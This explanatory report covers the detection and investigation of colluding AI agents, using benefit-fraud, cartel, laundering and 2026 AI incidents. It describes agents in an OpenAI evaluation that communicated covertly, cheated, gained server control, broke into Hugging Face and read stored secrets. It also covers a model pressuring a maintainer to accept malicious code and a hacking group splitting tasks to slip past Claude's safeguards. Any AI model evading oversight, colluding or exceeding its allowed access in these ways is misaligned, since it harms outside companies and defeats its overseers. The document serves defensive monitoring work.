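Michigan's unemployment agency often made fraud findings without investigating. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS system flagged suspected benefit fraud and, in most cases, also issued the finding. Failing to return a questionnaire or giving certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the state demanded repayment and penalties of up to four times the original sum. The state also seized wages and tax refunds, and some people lost their homes.

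The errors came to light when people challenged the accusations and their lawyers found that the state had no evidence for them (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Local reporters and a state audit added to the pressure. In a first review, the agency found that 20,965 of 22,427 cases were not fraud (Michigan Building Trades, 2017, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*). The widely quoted 93% error rate comes from this review and covers only the cases in it.

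In 2017, the agency completed a fuller review, re-examining every fraud finding that nobody had appealed. Its cases from the period involved 49,910 people. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports the results.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
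| Investigator, after a computer flag | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Findings that involved an investigator were more reliable, though the agency may have sent investigators the stronger cases. Even so, 44% is a very high share, which suggests that adding a person does little good if that person lacks evidence or tends to trust the flag. The agency said that most people whose findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. So the system could correctly detect a problem with a claim but wrongly attribute it to fraud. A fleet monitor can likewise detect real coordination but mistake it for misbehaviour when somebody had approved it.

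The agency began refunding $20.8 million, and the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR (2017). In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement, but it excluded many victims because it covered only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015. Of the 8,205 people who qualified, 3,206 filed claims, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*.

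The Dutch tax authority wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefits and demanded back what it had already paid. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority for stopping payments to 232 families because it suspected their childcare agency. The scale of the scandal became known in 2018, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Parents had trouble defending themselves because they could not see the case against them. In Tweede Kamer's *Toeslagenouders die benadeeld worden omdat hun dossiers niet worden verstrekt* (2026), an MP recalls parents going to the tax office in November 2019 to ask for their files.

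By the end of 2025, the government had assessed nearly 70,000 parents who asked for compensation and recognised 43,753 as victims, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). That is just over 60%, but the parents who applied were not a random sample of those accused, so it is not the error rate of the original accusations. Recognised victims received an average of about €40,400, or €1.7 billion in total, and the whole recovery operation had cost €6.9 billion. A quick first check had failed to recognise 14,805 of these victims, about a third. Courts set the recovery agency 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it missed 14,083 of them.

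The government may also have compensated parents who were not victims, and in June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that there were at least 20,000 of them. Officials had believed parents who said they received no letter before their benefits were stopped, because they assumed that the tax authority's records of these letters were incomplete. Government auditors have since confirmed that the records exist and are accurate. In Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), the responsible minister rejects NRC's figure. She argues that the records show only that a standard letter was sent, not whether or how a parent replied, and that there were often several reasons for recognising someone as a victim. She refuses to repeat the assessments, so the true number will probably remain unknown.

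In Michigan, the agency took an unreturned form as proof of fraud. In the Dutch recovery, officials may have taken a letter they hadn't looked for as evidence of mistreatment. An operator that finds a gap in an agent's logs should treat it as missing information, not as evidence that the agent did or didn't misbehave.

### How sure to be before acting

An operator does not need as much evidence to close a shared folder as to accuse a customer of fraud. It should act if the chance that the group is guilty exceeds

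required probability = harm of acting against an innocent group ÷ (that harm + harm of leaving a guilty group alone)

The table uses invented costs and assumes that leaving a guilty group alone costs $19,000.

| Action | Harm if the group is innocent | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Close a shared channel | $1,000 | 5% |
| Stop the agents and discard their work | $19,000 | 50% |
| Close the customer's account | $171,000 | 90% |

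If only 8% of a monitor's alarms are correct, a single alarm justifies closing the channel but neither of the other actions. Idowu and colleagues recommend a similar escalation, with closer scrutiny after a weak flag, an audit and restricted communication after stronger evidence, and sanctions only after a high-confidence finding.

### Investigating a flagged group

An investigator should know beforehand what result would clear the agents, or every result may end up counting against them.

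| Step | What would help to clear the agents |
|---|---|
| Preserve the logs, prompts, notes and shared files | The records show that someone approved the coordination |
| Search for linked agents | The links come from assigned work, and no unexplained exchange remains |
| Rerun each suspect separately | It behaves the same way without the others and has no saved plan |
| Test innocent explanations | Unconnected agents behave the same way in the same circumstances |
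| Identify the shared cause | The cause is a fault or instruction that the agents did not create |
| Restrict access or stop the agents | An independent reviewer cannot reproduce the evidence |

The reviewing agent approved 38 of 40 changes from one author, although it normally approves 70%. The operator first copies the records to storage that the agents cannot reach, because an agent may finish its task and disappear within minutes. These records may be enough to explain the high approval rate. For example, a planner may have told the reviewer to check this author's work lightly because another agent had already tested it.

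If they don't, the operator looks for other agents that exchanged files or messages with the pair. It should decide in advance which links and dates to include, because in a busy fleet a long enough chain of links will reach almost every agent. A link justifies examining an agent but not restricting it. The Dutch tax authority treated links as grounds for restriction when it stopped childcare benefits for 232 families because of their connection to one childcare agency.

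Suppose the approval rate falls from 95% to 70% when the operator reruns the reviewer without the author's name and messages. The cause may be harmless, such as this author always attaching test results. If so, the reviewer should be equally lenient with other authors who attach them, and the operator can close the case once it confirms this.

Now suppose the cause is a line in the reviewer's notes saying that this author's work needs no review, and the approval rate returns to normal when the operator deletes that line. The finding then depends heavily on who added the line, which the write log records. If the author's agent added it, that agent manipulated the reviewer, and the reviewer may have been a victim rather than a partner. Messages in which they arranged the favour would be evidence of collusion. If an engineer added it to clear a backlog, neither agent colluded, and the engineer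 needs to know what happened.

The operator should then make the smallest change that removes the cause, which here means deleting the line and checking the approved code again. If it also restricts a customer's agents, it should show the customer the evidence and have someone else review the decision. Appeals can catch many errors. Outside the MiDAS review, Michigan's administrative judges reversed or changed 41% of the unemployment agency's decisions appealed to them in the year to September 2016.

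### Stopping a group or watching it longer

Stopping a suspect immediately limits the damage, but it may warn the other members of the group or remove the only evidence that leads to them. For this reason, competition authorities usually search several firms on the same day.

Suppose an operator has found two members of a group, and each member causes $1,000 of damage a day. If the operator stopped only those two and there were three others, the three would continue for 30 days and cause $90,000 of damage. If it instead watched for a week, then found and stopped all five, the damage would be $35,000. But if there were no other members, watching for a week would allow $14,000 of damage that stopping the two immediately would have prevented. On these figures, watching is worthwhile if the chance that the three others exist is more than about 20%.

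The calculation assumes that the damage is steady and that a week is long enough to find everyone. If agents are copying out customer data or deleting backups, even one more hour may do too much damage, and the operator should stop them at once. Idowu and colleagues argue that people need the power to freeze the whole environment in such an emergency. Freezing it could itself do harm if the agents run something that others depend on, such as hospital scheduling.

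Unlike investigators of firms, the operator can let suspected agents keep working while redirecting their actions to a copy of the system, where payments don't go through and messages reach nobody outside. The agents may then reveal other members of the group without doing further harm. But they may notice the change, for example because no real customer replies, so this works best for a short time.

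### Finding where the fault lies

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, prompt, notes and surroundings, so the operator can often locate a fault by changing one of these at a time. In the invented example below, a group of agents approves too much insecure code.

| Version tested | Insecure changes approved |
|---|---|
| Original agents | 60% |
| Same agents without their saved notes | 58% |
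| Same agents with a new prompt | 12% |
| Different model with the original prompt | 57% |

The prompt is the likely cause, so replacing the agents with fresh copies would not help. If changing the model had also reduced the figure to 12%, the cause would be the combination of model and prompt, and changing either would fix it. If only a different model helped, the cause would probably be in the original model's training. Idowu and colleagues point out that it is hard to trace collusion to particular weights or training episodes, but an operator can still return to an earlier version of the model without knowing exactly what went wrong.

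A developer can easily replace a banned agent with an altered copy, so sanctions also depend on when an altered agent counts as a new one. Idowu and colleagues call this an open question. For safety purposes, an operator can avoid the question by keeping any version built from a restricted agent under restriction until it passes the behavioural test that the original failed, plus new tests that the developer has not seen.

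Finding the technical cause of harm does not settle who is responsible for it. A faulty prompt may explain why the agents approved insecure code, but a person wrote the prompt, and someone else may have ignored earlier alerts. Idowu and colleagues worry that sanctions could unfairly punish organisations for behaviour they never programmed. This is a good reason to consider what an operator could have foreseen before fining it, but a weaker objection to requiring repairs, since the operator is often the only party able to make them.

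### Would agents inform on each other?

Idowu and colleagues propose giving immunity to the first agent that breaks from a collusive pattern and hands over its logs. The payoff table works differently for copies of one model. Each firm confesses because it fears being the only one to stay silent, but copies will often make the same choice. If they always did, the only possible results would be +10 each for silence and −50 each for confession. Even if they matched only 90% of the time, an agent that treated its own choice as a guide to its copy's would expect −1 from silence and −45 from confession. Agents may not reason this way, but leniency cannot be relied on to divide copies as it divides firms.

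The threatened fine is another weak point, because it can't deter an instance that ends with its task. A lower score does affect an agent that is still learning. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which penalties for high prices brought collusion between learning algorithms close to zero. But a language-model agent usually doesn't learn from a penalty unless its developer uses the result in training, and that training could also teach later versions to hide collusion. An agent that drifted into collusion by reacting to prices may also not know that it has anything to confess.

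In 2023, Banerjee suggested a rule that does not require a confession. The marketplace guarantees the income of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the other sellers retaliate by cutting theirs. In theory, sellers then race to cut prices and the marketplace never has to pay.

Agents that watch their peers are more promising, if they run on a different model and have no stake in the outcome. Idowu and colleagues suggest paying such agents a bounty for reports that an overseer confirms. A bounty with no penalty for wrong reports would encourage them to report everything. If a correct report earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 1, an agent that maximises its points should report whenever it thinks the chance of collusion is above 1 in 11. Raising the penalty to 10 points moves the threshold to 1 in 2. The operator should also require each report to identify specific log entries,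 so that a reviewer can check it without trusting the agent that made it. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents could still take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect rewards.

Some agents already report problems without a reward. In Anthropic's rewriting experiment, for example, agents asked for a human to step in. But the conflict they reported was hurting all of them, so this is weak evidence that agents would report a scheme that benefited them.

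Leniency makes more sense for the companies behind the agents, which have money and reputations to lose and will still exist when the investigation ends. A marketplace could offer a reduced penalty to the first company that reports collusion by its own agents and hands over their prompts and internal records.

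## Cases in which detection failed

Michigan's benefit system accused thousands of people of fraud they had not committed. The opposite failure, letting misconduct continue, can happen even when a monitor works. In several of the cases below, people or software noticed part of the problem weeks or years before anyone stopped it.

### A tool that each buyer ran alone

In July 2017, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) released a free program that public buyers could use to check their tenders. According to the CMA's *Screening for cartels* (2017), the program would identify any procurement exercises that showed signs of bid rigging. Buyers asked for a login, downloaded the program and ran it on their own data. The CMA has since withdrawn it, and the withdrawal notice gives no reason.

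In *‘Screening for Cartels’ in Public Procurement*, Sanchez-Graells (2019) argued that the CMA's screening tool was not fit for purpose. He found that it could do much less than other models the CMA had considered, and he accused the authority of dismissing its own consultants' recommendations. Because each buyer ran the program separately, the CMA could not use the results to train and improve it. Publishing the tool also showed cartels which patterns to avoid. A buyer whose tenders passed might wrongly conclude that its suppliers were competing.

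The demolition cartel that the CMA fined in 2023 continued for almost a year after the tool's release. Because the cartel worked for many different clients, a client that ran the tool might have had only one rigged contract to examine.

These criticisms explain why the tool was weak, but they don't show how many cartels it missed. A company would create the same blind spot if each team monitored only its own agents, because a group of colluding agents spread across several teams might look normal to every team.

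### Payments that TD Bank never checked

In October 2024, the American arm of Canada's TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the law that requires banks to guard against it. It agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the US Justice Department's announcement of the plea, the bank's automated monitoring left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, unchecked between January 2018 and April 2024. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

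A monitor's recall means little if the monitor checks so few transactions. If laundering is spread evenly across all transactions,

share of laundering caught = share of transactions monitored × recall on those transactions

A system with 80% recall that covers 8% of transactions would catch only 6.4% of the laundering.

Some of the laundering was also obvious to the bank's staff. One network deposited large amounts of cash at branches and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. In early 2021, an employee saw the network buy more than $1 million in bank cheques with cash in a single day and asked how this could not be money laundering, and a colleague replied that it was. The bank's mandatory reports on the cash failed to name the man depositing it. He pleaded guilty in February 2022, more than two years before the bank did.

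Better detection software would not have helped with this network unless someone had acted on what the staff already knew. Operators of AI agents should therefore give employees a way to report what they see, and should measure how much of the agents' activity their monitors cover.

### Medicare stopped paying, but other insurers did not

In June 2025, American prosecutors announced what they called the largest health care fraud case, by loss amount, that they had ever charged. The investigation, Operation Gold Rush, began in 2023, according to Axios' *DOJ boasts record-breaking $14.6B health fraud "takedown"* (2025). The alleged fraud targeted Medicare, the public insurance programme for elderly and disabled people. CMS (2025), the agency that runs Medicare, counted 19 defendants in five court districts.

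The IRS's *Eleven defendants indicted in multibillion health care fraud scheme* (2025) sets out allegations that a criminal organisation based in Russia and elsewhere bought dozens of medical supply companies that could already bill Medicare, and paid other people to pose as their owners. The organisation then allegedly used the stolen identities of more than a million Americans to submit $10.6 billion in false claims. The Spokesman-Review lists urinary catheters and glucose monitors among the supplies.

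The organisation bought existing companies, which helped it avoid the checks that Medicare makes on new suppliers. *The Nation's Challenge to Combat Durable Medical Equipment Fraud in Medicare* (2026), by the health department's inspector general (HHS-OIG), explains that Medicare has no single source of ownership data and has to compare several, including state records that may be inaccurate, to discover that a supplier has changed owners.

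The billing itself was much easier to notice. In February 2024, BenefitsPRO (2024) reported that suppliers had billed Medicare for catheters for more than 450,000 people in 2023, up from about 50,000 in previous years. By then, doctors, state insurance departments and health care groups were publicly warning of a scam. Medicare's analysts had noticed too. According to GAO's *Medicare* (2026), the agency suspended payments in 2023 and 2024 to 15 suppliers that had allegedly tried to bill more than $4 billion for catheters nobody received. It said this prevented more than 99% of the payments.

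However, Medicare usually pays only 80% of the cost of such supplies, and most patients have a second insurer that covers the rest. Medicare's payment system automatically forwards each claim to that insurer, and it kept doing so after Medicare had suspended a supplier. Until December 2025, Medicare did not tell the other insurers about suspensions. Prosecutors estimate that Medicare paid the companies in the Gold Rush case about $41 million and the supplemental insurers paid them nearly $900 million. More than 95% of the money therefore came from insurers that Medicare had not told about the suspensions. HHS-OIG says such payments may encourage fraudsters to keep submitting claims after Medicare has stopped paying.

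The size of this loss is uncertain. Representatives of private insurers told GAO that private plans may have paid tens of millions of dollars in the catheter scheme, and GAO's own analysis found that state programmes had paid at least $196,000. These figures cover only the 15 catheter suppliers, while the prosecutors' estimate covers dozens of companies and several kinds of equipment. That may not explain the whole difference. Authorities had recovered little of the money by June 2025, when the IRS reported seizures of about $27.7 million. Four of the 11 people charged in New York had been arrested, and the other seven were still at large.

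Fraudsters have also adapted to Medicare's screens. One screen flags claims in which the patient has no previous relationship with the doctor who supposedly ordered the equipment. According to HHS-OIG, fraudsters responded by buying lists that match patients with their real doctors. CMS (2026) announced in September that it had identified another 11 suppliers with more than $3.4 billion in suspected fraudulent billing. None of them had submitted a claim before 2025. This time, the agency barred the suppliers from receiving payments from private Medicare plans as well as from the agency itself.

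An operator can make the same mistake by blocking an agent on one system while other systems still accept its requests. The alert has to reach every system where the agent can still do harm.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a publicly documented benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI was running the benchmark internally and had reduced the agents' safeguards to find out what they could do. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

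The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could all reach the package server and used it to post messages to each other. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on the server asking others for a missing file | No response reported |
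| Late May | They exchanged notes and reached the internet | An internal team at OpenAI saw both kinds of activity |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator access to the server | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the evaluation but let it continue |
| 4–6 July | Their heavy use put the server out of action | Responders rebuilt the server, which erased the message board |
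| 7–8 July | They created a new board and reached the internet again | OpenAI had restarted the evaluations on 7 July |
| 10 July | One found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
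| 19 July | They took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert about unusual identity-related activity led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluations |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and then the public |

The alert on 19 July came 68 days after the first note and eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and gained control of the cluster.

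### Warnings that nobody connected

The team that saw the message board in late May knew that agents were communicating without permission. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in July were unaware of the board's significance.

The alert on 27 June should have been even harder to overlook. It concerned agents scanning the research network, and the responders who investigated it found agents using the package server as a message board. On-call staff still said there was no need to stop the evaluation. They may have thought the scanning was part of the test, since ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. But the test did not require agents in separate runs to communicate, so a record of approved contacts might have led to a different decision.

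When the server failed on 4 July, responders found unauthorised accounts and other signs of a takeover. They removed the shared credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and built a new server. These repairs were sensible, but they did not address why the agents had compromised the server. OpenAI had kept the old server's storage, so the erased messages may still have been available to anyone who knew to look for them.

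Three groups of staff had therefore seen unapproved communication, suspicious scanning and a compromised server within six weeks. OpenAI could have connected their reports because all three involved the package server. The responders in July would then have found two earlier reports about the machine they were repairing.

Deleting the board also did not change what the agents had learned. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents could use the first board. When the company later reviewed one training run, it found the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. The agents had a new board within about a day of the evaluations restarting.

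### From one request for help to 700 attackers

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the new board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both organisations that study AI risk.

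The message board began when an agent decided that its task was impossible and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Many wanted to cheat, and they attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the evaluation was scored. A few agents acted as coordinators. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the same coordinator.

On 11 July, after one agent had shown a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Agents with different tasks all turned to the same outside target within hours, which is the kind of burst that tests for lockstep behaviour are designed to detect.

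OpenAI quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and refused to help, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then ran it after a fellow agent posted an approval with a six-minute deadline. Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had reported the group. This is a poor sign for plans that rely on agents to report each other, although these agents had reduced safeguards and many stood to gain from cheating.

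OpenAI's monitoring did not end the attack. Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected external process probably killed them. Activity had already fallen by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The harm might have been greater if the coordinators had kept running until OpenAI noticed them a week later.

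### Evidence in the logs

The agents began almost all their messages with the letters "zz", so the investigators could find the messages by searching for those letters. Of roughly 20 million files and directories in the part of the server the agents used, about 1.2 million had names that began with "zz", and most of these were fragments of shared files. Nobody could have known to search for "zz" beforehand. But a package server is for downloading software, so an alert could have flagged agents that created large numbers of new entries, regardless of what the messages said.

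The evaluation's results offered another clue. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved:

(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI could have watched the agents with unsolved tasks more closely, as a bank can make its alerts more accurate by concentrating on riskier customers. It could also have removed tasks that were probably impossible. The agents' behaviour was partly a correlated failure, because many of them faced the same kind of hopeless task and looked for a way around it. Their separate attempts to cheat then became coordinated because they shared a board.

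### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI already had monitors reading its models' written reasoning during much of its internal coding work and many training runs, but not during these evaluations. Anderson describes the monitoring as intentionally disabled, while OpenAI says it had not extended its safeguards to all internal evaluations. Either way, the company was testing some of its most capable agents with less supervision than it gave agents doing ordinary work.

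OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour, so the incident is no longer a fair test of them. OpenAI also does not report how often the monitors flag innocent runs. And an alert might not have stopped the attack, since the staff who investigated the 27 June alert let the evaluation continue.

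OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff would have been expected to pause the evaluation on 27 June unless they had concluded that the alert was false. OpenAI is also building a way to stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

The rule will disrupt a lot of legitimate work if severe alerts are often wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a proper review takes two hours and OpenAI receives 20 severe alerts a week, of which two are real. Responders might clear six false alerts within 30 minutes, but they would have to pause 12 harmless runs along with the two harmful ones. That may be acceptable when the agents can break into other companies. Staff would be tempted to clear alerts too quickly, so OpenAI would also need to check a sample of those they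 dismissed.

### Two halves of the same investigation

Hugging Face detected the intrusion sooner than OpenAI did, although it knew nothing about the agents. Its security system uses a language model to sort through alerts, and the company noticed the attack when the system linked several related signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days.

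Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. An operator that plans to investigate its agents with a commercial model should check beforehand that the model will process malicious material.

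Hugging Face could see what the attackers had done but did not know that OpenAI was running them, and OpenAI did not know where its agents had gone. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. Three days later, the two companies realised that the attackers were OpenAI's agents, after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents kept their files.

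Any one of these links might have had an innocent explanation, but together they were strong evidence of a single incident. The companies could have found the links sooner if they had been able to compare such identifiers automatically, much as banks can compare scrambled card numbers. That would have required OpenAI to record which outside services its agents contacted and to recognise that another company might need this information.

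### Limits of the outside review

Wijk and colleagues provide independent evidence about what the agents did, but not about why OpenAI failed to notice. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. They focused on 7 to 13 July, so the account of the sightings in May and June comes mainly from OpenAI.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 transcripts, many far too long to read in full, so they used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do much of the analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They noticed no deliberate lies, but the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying and made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch.

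When an operator uses a model to monitor other copies of the same model, the monitor may share their blind spots, and reading their messages may influence it. Using a model from another developer would reduce these risks but not remove them.

### Public channels and divided tasks

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported similar coordination during its tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson, instances of the model coordinated through public code repositories with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. In the same tests, the model tried to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. Anderson considers the coordination less serious than in OpenAI's case.

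Rebuilding an internal server would not close this kind of channel, because the agents used a public website. The evaluator can log its agents' requests to the site, but only the company that runs the site has complete account records. The evaluator also has to compare separate test runs, because an agent reading a stranger's code repository may seem to be doing ordinary research.

In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 used Anthropic's Claude to break its harmful plans into tasks that looked harmless, then gave the tasks to other instances of Claude. Anthropic's safeguards failed to identify the purpose of the tasks. Anthropic reports that it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and that the group had targeted about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully.

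In this case the agents were following the plan of the group that controlled them, but Anthropic considered it coordinated misuse by a customer. A monitor that judged each task separately could miss the misuse because each task could look harmless on its own. The model provider needs to link tasks to the account or operator behind them before it can judge their purpose.

### Causes across the cases

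The table includes only failures that somebody eventually discovered, so they may not be typical. It omits misconduct that left no traces or that nobody investigated. Cases were also more likely to be discovered if staff had seen something, because investigators could then find the staff's messages and reports.

| Cause | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Data missing or scattered | British buyers could check only their own tenders. Medicare had no reliable record of who owned its suppliers. |
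| Monitoring absent | TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume unchecked. OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the evaluations. |
| Observations never connected | OpenAI's responders in July did not know what colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half the evidence until 20 July. |
| Warning seen but not acted on | TD Bank's staff recognised the laundering. OpenAI's responders found the message board in June and let the evaluation continue. |
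| Alarm sent to too few people | Medicare suspended suppliers without telling the insurers that shared the bills. |
| Tool that could not learn from its errors | The CMA could not use buyers' results to improve its program. |
| Repair that left the cause in place | OpenAI rebuilt the server, but the agents still had impossible tasks and soon created a new board. |
| Tasks judged separately | GTG-1002 divided its campaign into pieces that looked harmless. |
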